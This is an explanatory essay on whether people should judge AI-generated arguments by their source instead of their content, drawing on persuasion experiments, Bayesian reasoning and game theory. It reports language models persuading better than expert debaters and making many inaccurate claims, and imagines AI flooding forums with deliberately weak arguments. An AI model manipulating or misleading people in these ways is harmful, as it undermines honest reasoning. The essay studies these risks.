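# Defending against AI-generated arguments by judging the speaker instead of the argument

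## The problem of arguments for any conclusion, and the proposed defence

A convincing argument normally counts as evidence for its conclusion because we assume that people find it easier to argue well for true claims than for false ones. Large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, put that assumption in doubt because anyone can use one to produce a fluent argument for almost any position within seconds. An *argument-generating system* takes a conclusion and an audience and produces persuasive arguments for that conclusion, whether or not it is true.

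There are two ways to decide how much such an argument should change one's mind. *Content checking* means examining the argument's premises, evidence and reasoning. *Source filtering* means judging the argument by the credibility of whoever offers it, where *credibility* covers both competence on the question and honesty about it. A speaker can have one without the other. For example, an honest neighbour may know nothing about vaccines, while a tobacco company's toxicologist may know the evidence on smoking well but withhold results that would hurt the company. Most people already use both methods, for instance when they take a doctor's word on a dose but argue with the same doctor about politics. Under the proposed defence, they would stop checking the content of AI-generated arguments entirely and instead judge whether the speaker is credible.

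### The exchange that posed the question

The idea goes back to a comment thread on Jessica Taylor's post *autopoietic systems and difficulty of agi alignment*, on Agent Foundations, a forum for theoretical work in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend for them. Wei Dai, a computer engineer who writes on alignment, imagined software that would take any conclusion, including a moral one, and a target audience, and return the most convincing arguments for that conclusion. Once such software existed, he thought, nobody could take part in a discussion, online or offline, without risking that someone would hijack their values. Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, replied that people now alive might well see a world where it is considered risky to let a web browser uncritically display an untrusted party's sentences. He was asked, reasonably,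 how the browser would know whom to trust if malware could take over a friend's account and spread disinformation from it.

Ben Hoffman (2017), who posts as Benquo, responded to the exchange a short time later in *Defense against discourse*. He asked whether most people might already live in the world Dai was predicting. He suggested that taking arguments at face value is a "security vulnerability" for a person with no trusted filter. Such a person, in his view, would be sensible to dismiss the abstract argument and judge whether the speaker seems friendly or unfriendly by signs of group membership that are hard to fake. (The first dated comments under his essay are from 17 October 2017, and he calls Taylor's post recent, so the thread is very probably from the same year.)

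Hoffman was responding to a dispute about an article by the writer Cathy O'Neil. She had sorted futurists into four camps, largely by who belonged to them and what they stood to gain, and had mostly passed over their arguments. The blogger Scott Alexander complained that she never gave a reason to think any camp right or wrong. Hoffman agreed with this description but thought her approach might have been right. He cited OpenAI as evidence. When the company announced its mission, he wrote, practically every credible argument about AI risk implied that the mission was a mistake, so an observer who had used those arguments to predict what people would do would have been badly wrong.

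He called the defence sad and close to a fully general way of shutting out discussion, and he also held that somebody has to engage with the content. He advised people who really are trustworthy to prove it through signals that are hard to fake.

One commenter under the essay defended the proposal by arguing that a person who is not qualified to evaluate the arguments can only evaluate the people making them. The commenter called this epistemic learned helplessness, the term Alexander had used when defending the practice of ignoring some convincing arguments. Hoffman did not think this fitted his example, because he believed the core arguments about AI risk were correct and was complaining that their effects had little to do with their content. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz, also responding under the essay, was willing to grant for the sake of argument that one may look at people instead of arguments,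 but he still found O'Neil's article a hit piece on a group her side disliked.

Mowshowitz's objection exposes a weakness in Hoffman's wording, because friendliness is a poor stand-in for credibility. Signs that a speaker belongs to one's own group may be some evidence that the speaker means well, but they are almost no evidence that the speaker knows the subject, and an opponent can be both honest and right. If people judged speakers by affiliation, each group would believe its own members' errors. The version of the defence worth taking seriously judges speakers by competence and honesty, which are much harder to observe.

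Daniel Kokotajlo, who writes forecasts of AI development, opened a 2020 essay on what he called persuasion tools with quotations from Dai and Hoffman. The term covered the analytics that campaigns use to tune their messages, news feeds, chatbots, and "coaches", programs that follow a conversation and advise the human persuader what to say next. He expected these tools to improve gradually, along with defences against them, and public reasoning to get moderately worse overall. He thought it possible but unlikely that the side with the truth would win more often if every side of a debate had equally powerful argument-making software. At the time, he had little evidence beyond the record of the internet.

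### What present systems can do

Experimenters have since measured much of what Dai imagined. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 76,977 British adults hold text conversations with one of 19 language models, ranging from small open models to GPT-4.5 and Grok-3-beta, which were among the most advanced that spring. The researchers gave each model a political stance from a politically balanced set of 707 issues and a persuasion strategy picked at random from eight. Participants rated their agreement with the stance before and after the conversation. The *attitude shift* is the difference between their final ratings and those of a control group that had no persuasive conversation, in points on a scale from 0 to 100.

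The average shift was 9.4 points. The researchers estimated that the most persuasive combination of model, instructions and training produced a shift of 15.9 points, and 26.5 points among people who initially disagreed with the stance. GPT-4o and GPT-4.5 were 41% and 52% more persuasive in conversation than through a 200-word written message. A month later, between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's original effect remained.

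Dai's software takes the audience as an input, but tailoring the case to each listener, a common fear about AI persuasion, turned out to be one of the weaker ways to make models more persuasive. Hackenburg and colleagues gave models the participant's initial opinion and reasons, and in some versions age, party and other details, and gained 0.43 points on average. Training for persuasion did more. In one method, a second model predicted how far each of a dozen or more candidate replies would move the listener, and the system sent the reply with the highest prediction. This raised a small open model, Llama 3.1 8B, from about 6 points to about 9, level with the GPT-4o of August 2024. A capable persuader therefore does not need a large company behind it, so the range of speakers a listener might have to identify is wide.

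The most effective strategy was simply to tell models to supply facts and evidence. This shifted attitudes by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 when models were told only to be as persuasive as they could. Some psychologically informed strategies did worse than that basic instruction, including moral reframing, which presents the case in terms of the listener's own values. Across strategies, each additional fact-checkable claim in a conversation was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. The correlation is high (0.76) but very imprecise, with an interval from 0.05 to 0.99, so the slope deserves more confidence than the correlation.

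The researchers used a language model with web search to rate the accuracy of 466,769 claims, and it rated 81% of them as more accurate than not. This share was lower in the more persuasive conditions. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o made accurate claims 62% of the time when told to use information and 78% of the time otherwise. For GPT-4.5, the figures were 56% and 70% in one experiment and 72% and 82% in another. In the maximally persuasive conditions, nearly 30% of claims were inaccurate. However, the inaccurate claims do not seem to have made the models more persuasive. When the researchers told one model to use fabricated information, it became less accurate and no more persuasive. Inaccuracy looks more like a by-product of making so many claims.

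*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) adds a comparison between AI and people who are good at persuading. Its four experiments included 6,923 participants and 18,978 conversations, and used later models such as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4. Three of the experiments measured attitudes to ten British policy stances. The human persuaders included elite debaters, all at least semifinalists in a major international competition. The debaters chose the stances themselves, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The table gives attitude shifts relative to a control group that chatted with ChatGPT-4o about a neutral topic.

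| Human persuaders | Number | Attitude shift they achieved (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Randomly recruited laypeople | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |

The researchers then let 43 of the debaters practise against the AI that had beaten them, reread their old conversations with the results marked, and see what the AI would have written in their place. The debaters improved by about one point, too little to distinguish from chance, and the AI kept a lead of 4.1 points. The debaters had written replies of 54 words in about a minute and a half, while the AI produced 294 words in under a second. When the researchers limited the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, it did exactly as well as the coached debaters.

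A fourth experiment measured donations instead of opinions. Participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking with Claude Opus 4.6 or with a canvasser from a firm that had raised funds for that charity for years. Compared with a control group, the canvassers raised the average donation by 6.6 pence and the AI raised it by 21.3 pence.

The best-known work on elections is Lin and colleagues' paper on persuading voters through dialogue with AI, published in *Nature* in December 2025. Hackenburg and colleagues cite it as evidence that AI can shift voter preferences. They also cite separate experiments in which chatbots talked people out of conspiracy theories and into them, which is strong, direct evidence that chatbot persuasion works whether or not the conclusion is true.

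Present systems fit Dai's description only partly. They will argue for a wide range of conclusions, and they do it better than the experts who have been tested in text. But they gain little from knowing the audience, and they fall well short of hijacking anyone's values. One conversation shifts views on policy questions by about 13 points, and most of that shift fades.

### Why content checking is under strain

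The result for the handicapped AI is the most instructive for anyone who would rather judge arguments than speakers. AI made about 37 fact-checkable claims per conversation without the handicap and about 12 with it. Across all the human and AI conditions, the number of claims predicted almost all of the variation in average persuasive effect, and it did so among humans alone as well. The conversations lasted a median of 14 minutes, so the AI without the handicap made a claim roughly every 23 seconds, and the listener also had to read the sentences around each claim and write replies. Even at two minutes per claim, checking all 37 would take about an hour and a quarter.

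People also failed to notice when checking was most needed. Hackenburg and colleagues asked participants whether their partner had lied or made things up, and the answers had almost no relation to the share of the partner's claims that were inaccurate (a correlation of 0.05). Participants who heard inaccurate claims felt they had learned just as much. Accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally associated with persuasion, so truth seems to have had no measurable advantage within these conversations. This is a reason to doubt that truth will come out ahead when both sides have the same tools.

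This evidence is limited because nobody asked the participants to verify anything, and a motivated reader with a search engine and enough time would do better. The handicap also changed message length and speed together, so the study cannot show whether listeners resisted the slower AI because they had time to think or because they met fewer claims. The researchers leave open why making more claims is more persuasive. Each claim may add a little, a longer list may be more likely to contain the one point that suits the listener, or people may take a long list as a sign of a strong case. If the last explanation is right, part of the effect does not depend on the content of the claims.

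Machines could do some of the checking. In the 2025 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, a search-enabled model's ratings of claims closely matched those of professional fact-checkers (a correlation of 0.84), and the model rated several hundred thousand claims. But a reader who relies on such a checker has to decide whether to trust it, which is source filtering again. A claim-by-claim check also misses what an advocate leaves out, and thirty-seven true statements chosen to favour one side can leave a reader worse informed than three chosen fairly.

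Source filtering could help here, because judging the speaker takes the same effort whether the speaker makes three claims or three hundred, and the listener can do it before reading any of them. In the 2026 experiments, the researchers measured persuasion without telling participants whether their partner was a human or an AI, so the results cannot show how well such a judgement protects people.

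### The sceptics' reply

Many of the reasons to doubt that AI persuasion matters outside the laboratory come from the researchers who ran these studies. Participants were paid to take surveys, so they gave political arguments more sustained attention than persuaders usually get from strangers. Hackenburg and colleagues called getting this attention a critical bottleneck in 2025, because the long, fact-heavy conversations that move people most may be the hardest to get them to hold voluntarily. In the 2026 paper, Hackenburg and colleagues add that, for mass persuasion, how many people a message reaches can matter more than how persuasive it is, and that an AI that is more persuasive than strangers may not be more persuasive than a friend or a family doctor. They also consider whether AI persuasion might become less effective as people learn to dismiss arguments they recognise as machine-made.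 They find the evidence for this weak so far, since researchers have not found that labelling a message as AI-generated makes it less persuasive.

The effects also faded over time, which supports the sceptics. In September 2026 the team resurveyed participants from the attitude experiments, a median of ten months after their conversations. Among those who answered, AI's effect had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. The effect on donations had also disappeared after four and a half months, when the researchers offered people a new bonus.

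Still, the "it's only a survey" objection is weaker than it might seem. Participants in the 2025 experiments could stop after two exchanges for the same fee, but on average they went on for seven. Giving away part of a £1 bonus is also a real act, though a small one. And if people had only been telling the researchers what they seemed to want to hear, it would be odd to find any trace of the effect ten months later. Attention may also be becoming less of a bottleneck. Hackenburg and colleagues note that hundreds of millions of people now talk to general-purpose chatbots every week, including about politics, and that campaigns reportedly use AI to hold two-way text conversations with voters.

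The sceptics are probably right about the size of a single conversation's effect, which is around two points after most of a year. But nobody in these studies talked with the same persuader day after day, as regular chatbot users do, and Hackenburg and colleagues leave to future research whether the effects of many conversations add up. Ordinary inattention may be enough defence for someone who only occasionally encounters an AI-generated argument. The case for a deliberate policy is stronger for people who often choose to consult AI systems.

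Such a policy has several steps, each dependent on the ones before it. A person has to decide how much weight a convincing argument deserves given who makes it, and refuse to be moved by arguments that fail this test, including some they cannot answer. They have to find out who is speaking and judge whether the speaker is competent and honest. Then they have to discount what they read accordingly, and keep discounting it after they have forgotten where the claim came from. If this is too much work for one person, they have to delegate it to a *trusted filter*, a person, institution or AI system they rely on to decide which arguments reach them or deserve belief. Finally, they have to check that the arrangement blocks falsehoods without blocking truths.

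## How much a convincing argument should count, given who makes it

Bayes' theorem, the rule of probability for revising a belief when new evidence arrives, gives the amount by which a convincing argument should move a listener. It is simplest to use with odds, meaning the chance that a claim is true divided by the chance that it is false:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior odds describe the listener's belief before the argument, and the posterior odds describe it afterwards. The *likelihood ratio* is the probability of an observation if the claim is true, divided by its probability if the claim is false. Here, the observation is that a particular speaker has shown the listener a convincing argument. If the speaker would have produced an equally convincing argument for a false claim, the ratio is one and the listener's belief should not change, however convincing the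 argument feels.

### A worked example

Suppose a listener thinks a claim has a 20% chance of being true, which is odds of 1 to 4. A careful speaker looks for a convincing argument and finds one for 60% of true claims and 20% of false ones, a likelihood ratio of 3. Hearing a convincing argument from this speaker raises the listener's odds to 3 to 4, or a probability of about 43%. If an argument-generating system finds a convincing argument 95% of the time whether the claim is true or false, the likelihood ratio is 1, and the listener's belief stays at 20% however impressive the argument is.

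Often the listener does not know which of the two is speaking. If both are equally likely, the listener will hear a convincing argument 77.5% of the time when the claim is true (the average of 60% and 95%) and 57.5% of the time when it is false. The ratio is about 1.35, so belief rises to about 25%.

The answer is lower than about 31%, the midpoint between 20% and 43%, because a convincing argument is also evidence of who is speaking. The system nearly always has one, while the careful speaker finds one for a claim this doubtful only 28% of the time. After hearing the argument, the listener should raise the probability that it came from the system from 50% to 77%. The table shows the same calculation for other mixtures of speakers.

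| Share of speakers who are argument-generating systems | Likelihood ratio | Belief after a convincing argument |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 3.00 | 43% |
| 10% | 2.31 | 37% |
| 30% | 1.66 | 29% |
| 50% | 1.35 | 25% |
| 90% | 1.05 | 21% |
| 100% | 1.00 | 20% |

Careful speakers lose more than half their influence when only three speakers in ten are machines of this kind, even though their arguments are as good as before. Both they and the listener would benefit greatly if the listener could recognise them.

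If a convincing argument is equally likely to be made whether its conclusion is true or false, the likelihood ratio is one, and Scott Alexander is right that ignoring the argument can be correct Bayesian practice. It is unclear whether the ratio is ever exactly one. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes on rationality and the risks of AI, described the extreme case in his essay *The Bottom Line*, where a "clever arguer" argues about which of two boxes contains a diamond. The arguer writes down whichever conclusion the higher bidder has paid for and then looks for reasons, so the written conclusion is evidence only of who paid more.

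The blogger dkl9 (2023), in *Clever arguers give weak evidence, not zero*, replied that convincing arguments are hard to make, and that for many false claims an arguer with ordinary resources cannot make one. dkl9 adds that someone who is easily convinced of false claims is convinced by the wrong things. Cheap language models have weakened the point about difficulty by changing what counts as ordinary resources. The point about listeners still holds, and it means that the ratio depends on the listener as much as on the speaker. If a chemist and a layperson hear the same system argue about the same solvent, the chemist will learn more from being convinced, because fewer false arguments would have convinced her.

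For ordinary listeners the ratio may be close to one, since inaccurate claims seem to have persuaded people about as much as accurate ones in Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments. But the researchers did not compare true conclusions with false ones, so we can't estimate the ratio directly from their results.

### When the speaker stops mattering

In 2007, Yudkowsky defended the principle that argument screens off authority, which seems to contradict all this. "Screening off" is a term from the theory of causal graphs, and he explains it with a garden sprinkler. The sprinkler runs for a tenth of the night, and while it runs, the pavement has a 90% chance of being slippery. Someone who knows only that it is night should put the chance of a slippery pavement at 9%. Someone who knows the sprinkler is on should put it at 90%, and learning that it is also night changes nothing, because night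 affects the pavement only through the sprinkler.

Expert opinion works in a similar way. If a claim is true, there tends to be evidence for it, and the evidence leads experts to believe it. Their belief is therefore a sign that evidence exists. But a listener who has the evidence and understands it no longer needs the sign:

P(claim | argument, expert's belief) = P(claim | argument)

Yudkowsky compares a famous geologist and a teenage delinquent who each make a surprising statement about rocks. The geologist deserves far more belief when neither gives an argument, but most of that advantage disappears if both give equally good technical arguments and the references check out.

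The screening-off principle is compatible with the calculation about speakers because they start from different observations. The calculation assumes only that the listener found the argument convincing. Screening off requires the listener to have checked it, and checking changes the numbers. Suppose the system can prove 30% of true mathematical claims to the satisfaction of a reader who is good at finding errors, but can get a bad proof past that reader for only 1% of false claims. The ratio is now 30, so a proof that satisfies the reader raises belief from 20% to 88%, even though the machine would have argued for anything. If the proof were simple enough to check completely, it would not matter at all who wrote it. The same is true of a premise that the reader can look up.

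Yudkowsky's claim applies only if the listener can follow the technical argument and the speaker has given all the support they took into account. He also admits that some reliance on authority always remains, because a good authority is more likely to know of any counterevidence and because judging a step in an argument may take decades of experience that the listener lacks.

When an AI system generates the argument, these exceptions cover most of what people argue about. Suppose a chatbot says that a trial of 400 patients found no side effects. A reader who doesn't look up the trial is trusting the chatbot that it exists, so the chatbot's honesty is part of the evidence. If the conclusion needs ten premises and the reader can verify nine, accepting it still requires trusting the chatbot about the tenth. Even if every premise is true, the system may have left out other relevant evidence.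 A human expert's argument is usually related to what convinced the expert, but the system may have started from the conclusion, in which case its instructions determined which evidence the reader saw.

### What true statements are worth when somebody has selected them

In *What Evidence Filtered Evidence?*, Yudkowsky (2007) uses a biased coin to show how much selection matters. The coin comes up heads either two thirds or one third of the time, and both are equally likely at the start. Someone tosses it ten times and truthfully reports that the fourth, sixth and ninth tosses were heads.

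If the speaker had decided beforehand to report those three tosses whatever they showed, each head favours the heads-biased coin by 2 to 1, so the odds are 8 to 1. If the speaker reports every head and no tails, the listener can infer that the other seven tosses were tails. Those seven count 128 to 1 the other way, which brings the odds to 1 to 16. The speaker might also report the three tosses only when the coin is almost certainly biased towards heads. The same true sentence can therefore be strong evidence for or against a conclusion, and the listener cannot tell which without knowing the speaker's rule for choosing what to report.

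This is a better argument for source filtering than the danger of lies, because it applies even to speakers whose claims are all true. In a comment under Yudkowsky's essay, the economist Robin Hanson asked which filters doctors, lawyers, parents and teachers typically apply. People have at least rough answers for those groups from long experience. They know much less about the filters of a chatbot, whose operator can change its instructions overnight without telling anyone.

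Yudkowsky also warns that people can abuse this idea by dismissing any unwelcome argument as filtered. For him, whether suspicion is justified depends on what the listener already knows. People who are annoyed by an argument usually know the subject and have heard their own side's best points, so they have no reason to think the speaker is hiding more good ones. They should still count an unwelcome fact as evidence. Suspicion makes more sense for someone who is new to a question and has heard only one side.

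Source filtering is therefore most useful to beginners, and beginners are also the people least able to judge who is competent.

### What a sceptical listener can learn from silence

Economists have studied speakers who choose which facts to reveal since at least the early 1980s, and reached a surprisingly encouraging result. In *Good News and Bad News*, Milgrom (1981) analysed what he called a persuasion game. A salesman earns a commission that grows with the quantity he sells, and he has several pieces of data about his product's quality. He may conceal any of them and be as vague as he likes, but he cannot misreport. The buyer knows the salesman's motives and decides how much to buy.

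Milgrom proved that in equilibrium, when each side responds sensibly to the other, a salesman reveals everything that matters to the buyer, including the bad data. The buyer assumes that anything he withholds is as bad as it could be, which Milgrom calls "extreme skepticism". A salesman with mediocre data therefore does better to show it than to let the buyer imagine something worse. Only the very worst data is not worth revealing, and the buyer infers it when the salesman withholds it.

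The salesman can always disclose everything, so he will never choose a report that leaves the buyer with a lower estimate of quality than the full data would. But a buyer who understands the salesman's strategy cannot be too optimistic on average across all possible products. Since the estimate is never too low, it must match the full data every time.

Milgrom's result depends on two assumptions:

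- The salesman's claims are verifiable. A demonstration of the product might ensure this, or a law against false advertising.
- The buyer knows what the salesman could have shown. Milgrom notes that in his model the buyer can, in effect, check even the statement "I have reported everything I know."

The first assumption fails when an argument-generating system can fabricate evidence. *Signaling Games* (2007), a game theory survey, defines a game as having verifiable information when each type of speaker has a signal that only that type can send. For example, only the maker of a safe drug can produce a genuine clean safety record. But if the listener cannot tell an invented record from a genuine one, the maker of a dangerous drug can send the same signal. Assuming the worst when information is missing does not help either, because a fabricator fills the gaps with invented evidence.

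The second assumption is doubtful even if the system never lies. A buyer knows roughly what tests a furnace should have passed, but a reader who asks a chatbot about the effects of rent control does not know which studies exist, so they will not notice if one is missing. And if the reader suspects that the speaker may not have the information, the speaker is under less pressure to disclose it, because silence has an innocent explanation.

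Milgrom and Roberts (1986), in *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, asked whether competition between persuaders solves the problem. They found that a sophisticated listener who is well informed about the relevant variables and about the persuaders' preferences may not need competition at all. For an unsophisticated or poorly informed listener, competition is not generally enough, though it can be if the persuaders' interests are sufficiently opposed. Yudkowsky reaches a similar view of courts: two opposed clever arguers are almost as good as one curious inquirer when there are two boxes, but many real questions have more than two sides. (Proposals to have AI systems debate each other rely on the same mechanism.)

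Milgrom also considered a buyer who can take in only a limited number of facts. The salesman then shows his best ones, so the buyer should assume that everything left out is no better than the weakest fact shown. Readers can apply the same rule to an advocate's long list of points, provided that the points are verifiable.

Milgrom's paper describes another equilibrium of the game that bears on Hoffman's defence. In it, the buyer decides to ignore every report, so the salesman says nothing informative. Milgrom sets this equilibrium aside as unreasonable because a buyer would be unlikely to ignore precise and relevant information. That is a good objection to ignoring a speaker whose claims can be verified, but a much weaker one when the speaker is a fabricator, whose precise and relevant statements may be invented.

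### A weak case from a strong generator

So far the argument has been convincing. When an argument-generating system produces a feeble one, the listener may learn a good deal more.

Suppose, again for illustration, that a system makes a convincing case for 99% of true claims and 90% of false ones. Success gives a ratio of only 1.1 and moves belief from 20% to about 22%. Failure happens for 1% of true claims and 10% of false ones, so it counts ten to one against the claim and drops belief to about 2%. The better the persuader, the more a poor performance counts against the conclusion, as long as the persuader does at least slightly better with true claims. (The system in the first example fails 5% of the time either way, so its failures carry no information.)

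Commenters under Yudkowsky's essay debated with him how belief should change while an advocate is still talking. Tom Breton argued that the listener should start below the ordinary prior, to compensate for the one-sided case to come. Yudkowsky disagreed, arguing that belief should start at the prior, rise with each point, and drop sharply when the advocate stops, because the listener then knows no more points are coming. An example from another commenter, g, supports Yudkowsky. If lightning kills the advocate just after he announces his conclusion, the listener has learned almost nothing and should still be at the prior. g also pointed out that a run of bad arguments lowers belief before the advocate finishes, since people usually lead with their better ones.

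These inferences are hard to apply to a language model because it can keep adding points for as long as someone reads, so the reader never sees it run out, which would be informative. The reader can create an artificial stopping point by asking for the three strongest points and judging those.

*Filtered data for a belief can rationally push you away*, a note on Gwern.net, treats arguments as random draws from a bell curve and the listener's belief as an estimate of the curve's average. A draw below the average lowers the estimate if the listener sees every draw, but can raise it if somebody is censoring the draws. For example, a listener who favors a policy and hears a weak argument against it may reasonably think that if this is the critics' best argument, the policy must be even better than it seemed. Psychologists have treated this reaction, called the "backfire effect", as irrational.

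Treating a weak argument as evidence against its conclusion is easy to exploit. A commenter called Kingreaper noted that a clever arguer could take money from the owner of one box and then argue absurdly for the other. An AI system could do the same on a large scale by flooding a forum with bad arguments for a position its operator wants to discredit. A weak argument therefore counts against its conclusion only when the listener knows which side the speaker is really on and believes the speaker was trying to persuade.

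### What happens when anyone can buy a good argument

Listeners also form these judgements about whole populations of speakers. In *Markets for Rhetorical Services*, Barron and Powell (2018) model what happens when speakers can pay for persuasive help, as firms do with advertising agencies and defendants do with lawyers. The audience sees how strong the case is, but not whether the speaker paid for help.

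They distinguish services that mostly help people with a true case from services that mostly help people with a false one. Suppose everyone starts with the careful speaker's success rates from the earlier example, 60% with a true case and 20% with a false one. The first kind of service might raise these to 90% and 25%, a ratio of 3.6, so a convincing argument would lift belief from 20% to 47%. The second kind might raise them to 90% and 80%, a ratio of about 1.1, so belief would reach only 22%. Either service helps speakers win over more listeners if the audience doesn't know about it. Once the audience knows, the second kind makes strong arguments less valuable for everybody, including speakers who never used it.

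A language model is more help in arguing for true claims than false ones when someone uses it to find real studies and state them clearly. That advantage disappears when someone asks it to defend an assigned conclusion and does not care whether the details are right.

In Barron and Powell's bleakest result, a seller can design any service it likes and its customers are all alike. Its most profitable design then leaves the audience learning nothing from what it hears. The model assumes a single seller and an audience that correctly guesses how many speakers buy, so the result is more a warning than a forecast. Barron and Powell also describe how American makers of patent medicines, beginning with a tonic called Dr. Shoop's Restorative, sent out pamphlets full of lies. Sales were good at first, but customers learned that any firm could make such claims, and their scepticism grew until the advertising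 market essentially collapsed. Barron and Powell think truth-in-advertising laws might help in such markets, which would restore Milgrom's first assumption by law.

### How people combine the speaker and the argument

Psychologists use the same mathematics to predict what people actually do. In Bayesian models of argument, the listener weighs the quality of the argument and the reliability of the source together. Reliability has two parts, trustworthiness and expertise, which closely match honesty and competence. If the listener is unsure whether the source is reliable or the argument strong, the model considers all four combinations:

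P(report | claim true) = the sum, over the four combinations, of P(report | claim true, that quality, that reliability) × P(that quality) × P(that reliability)

The likelihood ratio is this sum divided by a second one, calculated the same way for a false claim. The 25% for a speaker of unknown type in the earlier example comes from this calculation.

Karabelnicoff and Madsen (2025), in *Can you tell I used ChatGPT?*, tested such a model on workplace emails. They recruited 308 professionals in Britain, the United States and Canada, and analysed answers from 232 after excluding people who did not finish, failed attention checks or started out completely certain. Each participant read four exchanges in which one employee at an imaginary London marketing agency asked another for advice. The adviser was either reliable or unreliable, and the advice was based on either data or personal opinion.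 Before and after reading, participants estimated how likely the employee who asked was to follow the advice. Humans wrote all the emails, but for half of the participants the adviser's sign-off included the words "(Edited by ChatGPT)".

A reliable adviser raised the estimate by about 21 points more than an unreliable one, and a strong argument raised it by about 19 points more than a weak one. The ChatGPT notice lowered it by about 7 points. As the model predicts, argument strength also made more difference when the adviser was reliable. With inputs from a pilot study of 70 people, the model accounted for about 86% of the variation in beliefs, with or without the notice.

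The notice did not detectably change how much weight participants gave to either the adviser or the argument. Karabelnicoff and Madsen find this reassuring, because people still considered who was writing and how good the case was. It is less reassuring for source filtering, because the gap between strong and weak arguments should have shrunk if readers had thought that ChatGPT makes strong arguments easy to produce. Instead, readers discounted both by roughly the same amount, and an email full of statistics kept its advantage.

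They may have had good reason. "Edited" suggests that ChatGPT polished the wording while a known colleague supplied the facts and stood behind them, so the facts would deserve about as much weight as before. The experiment did not include an adviser who left the whole argument to ChatGPT. Participants were also predicting what somebody else would do, which is not quite the same as changing their own minds. And the data violated a statistical assumption of the main analysis. The researchers say this mainly limits conclusions about interactions, including whether the notice changed the weight of the argument.

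Among people who saw the notice, those with more positive feelings about AI were also more persuaded, by about 5 points for each additional point on a five-point attitude scale. This is reasonable on the Bayesian account, since people with different prior beliefs about a source should respond differently to the same message. It also means that a notice about AI will give the least protection to people who already like AI, whether or not the particular system deserves their trust.

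## Refusing to be moved by an argument you cannot answer

Most people feel they ought to accept an argument they cannot answer. A *dismissal policy* is a rule, adopted in advance, against changing one's mind in response to a certain class of arguments, even those one cannot answer. When an argument's likelihood ratio is one, meaning the listener would be equally likely to hear it whether its conclusion were true or false, the listener loses no evidence by following the policy. Deciding when to adopt the policy is hard because it will also protect a mistaken belief.

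### Rival theories that all convince

Scott Alexander defends such a policy in *Epistemic Learned Helplessness*, an essay on his blog Slate Star Codex. When he was young he read *Ages in Chaos*, in which Immanuel Velikovsky rewrote the chronology of the ancient world, and it seemed obviously correct. Then he read the rebuttals, which seemed just as obviously correct, and the same thing happened through several more rounds of replies. He got out of this cycle by reading other fringe historians. They all convinced him too, but their theories contradicted one another. The story of Noah's flood could not be a memory of the fall of Atlantis, a change in the Earth's orbit, a lost Ice Age civilisation and giant waves from a meteor strike all at once.

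He concluded that he was gullible about ancient history. He did not want to spend thirty years learning the field, so he now accepts what professors of archaeology believe. If someone gives him a good argument against their views, he will agree that it makes complete sense but will not change his mind.

At most one of those four accounts of the flood can be right, so at least three of the four arguments that convinced him were wrong. He could learn this about his own judgement without knowing any ancient history. Anyone with a chatbot can now run the same test in a few minutes by asking for the best case for each of two incompatible answers. If both cases are convincing, being convinced by an argument on that subject is only weak evidence that it is right.

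Alexander goes further than his reasoning supports when he says he will not admit even the slightest possibility that the argument is right. An uninformative argument gives him no reason to lower his estimate to zero.

He trusts his own reasoning in most cases and applies the policy only to notoriously deceptive arguments in fields he knows little about. He thinks people with little education need a broader rule, because any politician or crooked businessman could argue them into anything, and that they are right to refuse beliefs that sound "weird". But he points out that in some circles the claim that astrology doesn't work sounds weird.

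Alexander worries more about people who act on every argument. He mentions a study that found terrorists were disproportionately well-off and college-educated, and that many were engineers. He guesses that a clever engineer has never been misled by an argument too sophisticated for him to judge, so when he meets a good argument for terrorism, he follows it. This is speculation, and Alexander also mentions the rival idea that engineering trains people to see the world in black and white. Still, people can fail to refute an argument without living by it. The smartest people Alexander knows have no coherent answer to Nick Bostrom's argument that we may be living in a computer simulation, and none of them lives as if its conclusion were true.

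### The dogmatism paradox

In 1972 the philosopher Saul Kripke gave a lecture in Cambridge that included a puzzle about dismissal. Gilbert Harman put it into print the next year, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Paradoxes* gives its history. For any claim p, the argument runs:

1. I know that p is true.
2. Any evidence against p is therefore evidence against something true, so I know that it is misleading.
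3. I should disregard evidence that I know is misleading.
4. So I should disregard any future evidence against p.

The steps look reasonable, but the conclusion would let people ignore almost anything. In the Encyclopedia's example, a man knows his car is in the car park. Doug, a reliable colleague, then tells him he saw a tow truck take away a car just like it. By the argument above, Doug's report is misleading, so the man may ignore it. He may also ignore a call from the towing company and the empty space where he left the car.

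Harman replied that new evidence can destroy knowledge. Before Doug speaks, the man knows where his car is, so he knows that any report to the contrary would be misleading. Once he hears Doug's report, he no longer knows where it is, so he has lost his grounds for ignoring the report. Suppose he was 99% sure at first, and Doug's report is 200 times as likely if the car has gone as if it is still there. His confidence should then fall to about 33%.

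This reply does not quite cover dismissal policies, because people adopt them before the evidence arrives. *Fallibility and Dogmatism* (Salow 2024) credits John Hawthorne and Kripke himself with noticing this gap. If I know now that any evidence against p would mislead me, I seem to have reason to take precautions now, such as swallowing a pill that stops me changing my mind or avoiding everyone who disagrees with me.

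One answer is that almost everything we know has some small chance of being false, so the benefit of looking at the evidence if we are wrong can outweigh the risk that it misleads us. Bernhard Salow, a philosopher at Oxford, thinks we can solve the puzzle without appealing to probabilities. In one of his examples, you pick up a suitcase that feels like about 15 kg, and you believe it weighs between 12 and 18 kg. You could find out whether it weighs more than 17.5 kg. A dogmatist would decline, because learning that it doesn't would change nothing, and learning that it does would make you give up your true belief that it weighs less than 18 kg.

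Salow answers that finding out makes a difference only if the suitcase weighs more than 17.5 kg. If you suppose that it does, you can no longer be confident that it weighs less than 18 kg. So you have no reason to think that keeping the belief would be better in the one case where the decision matters.

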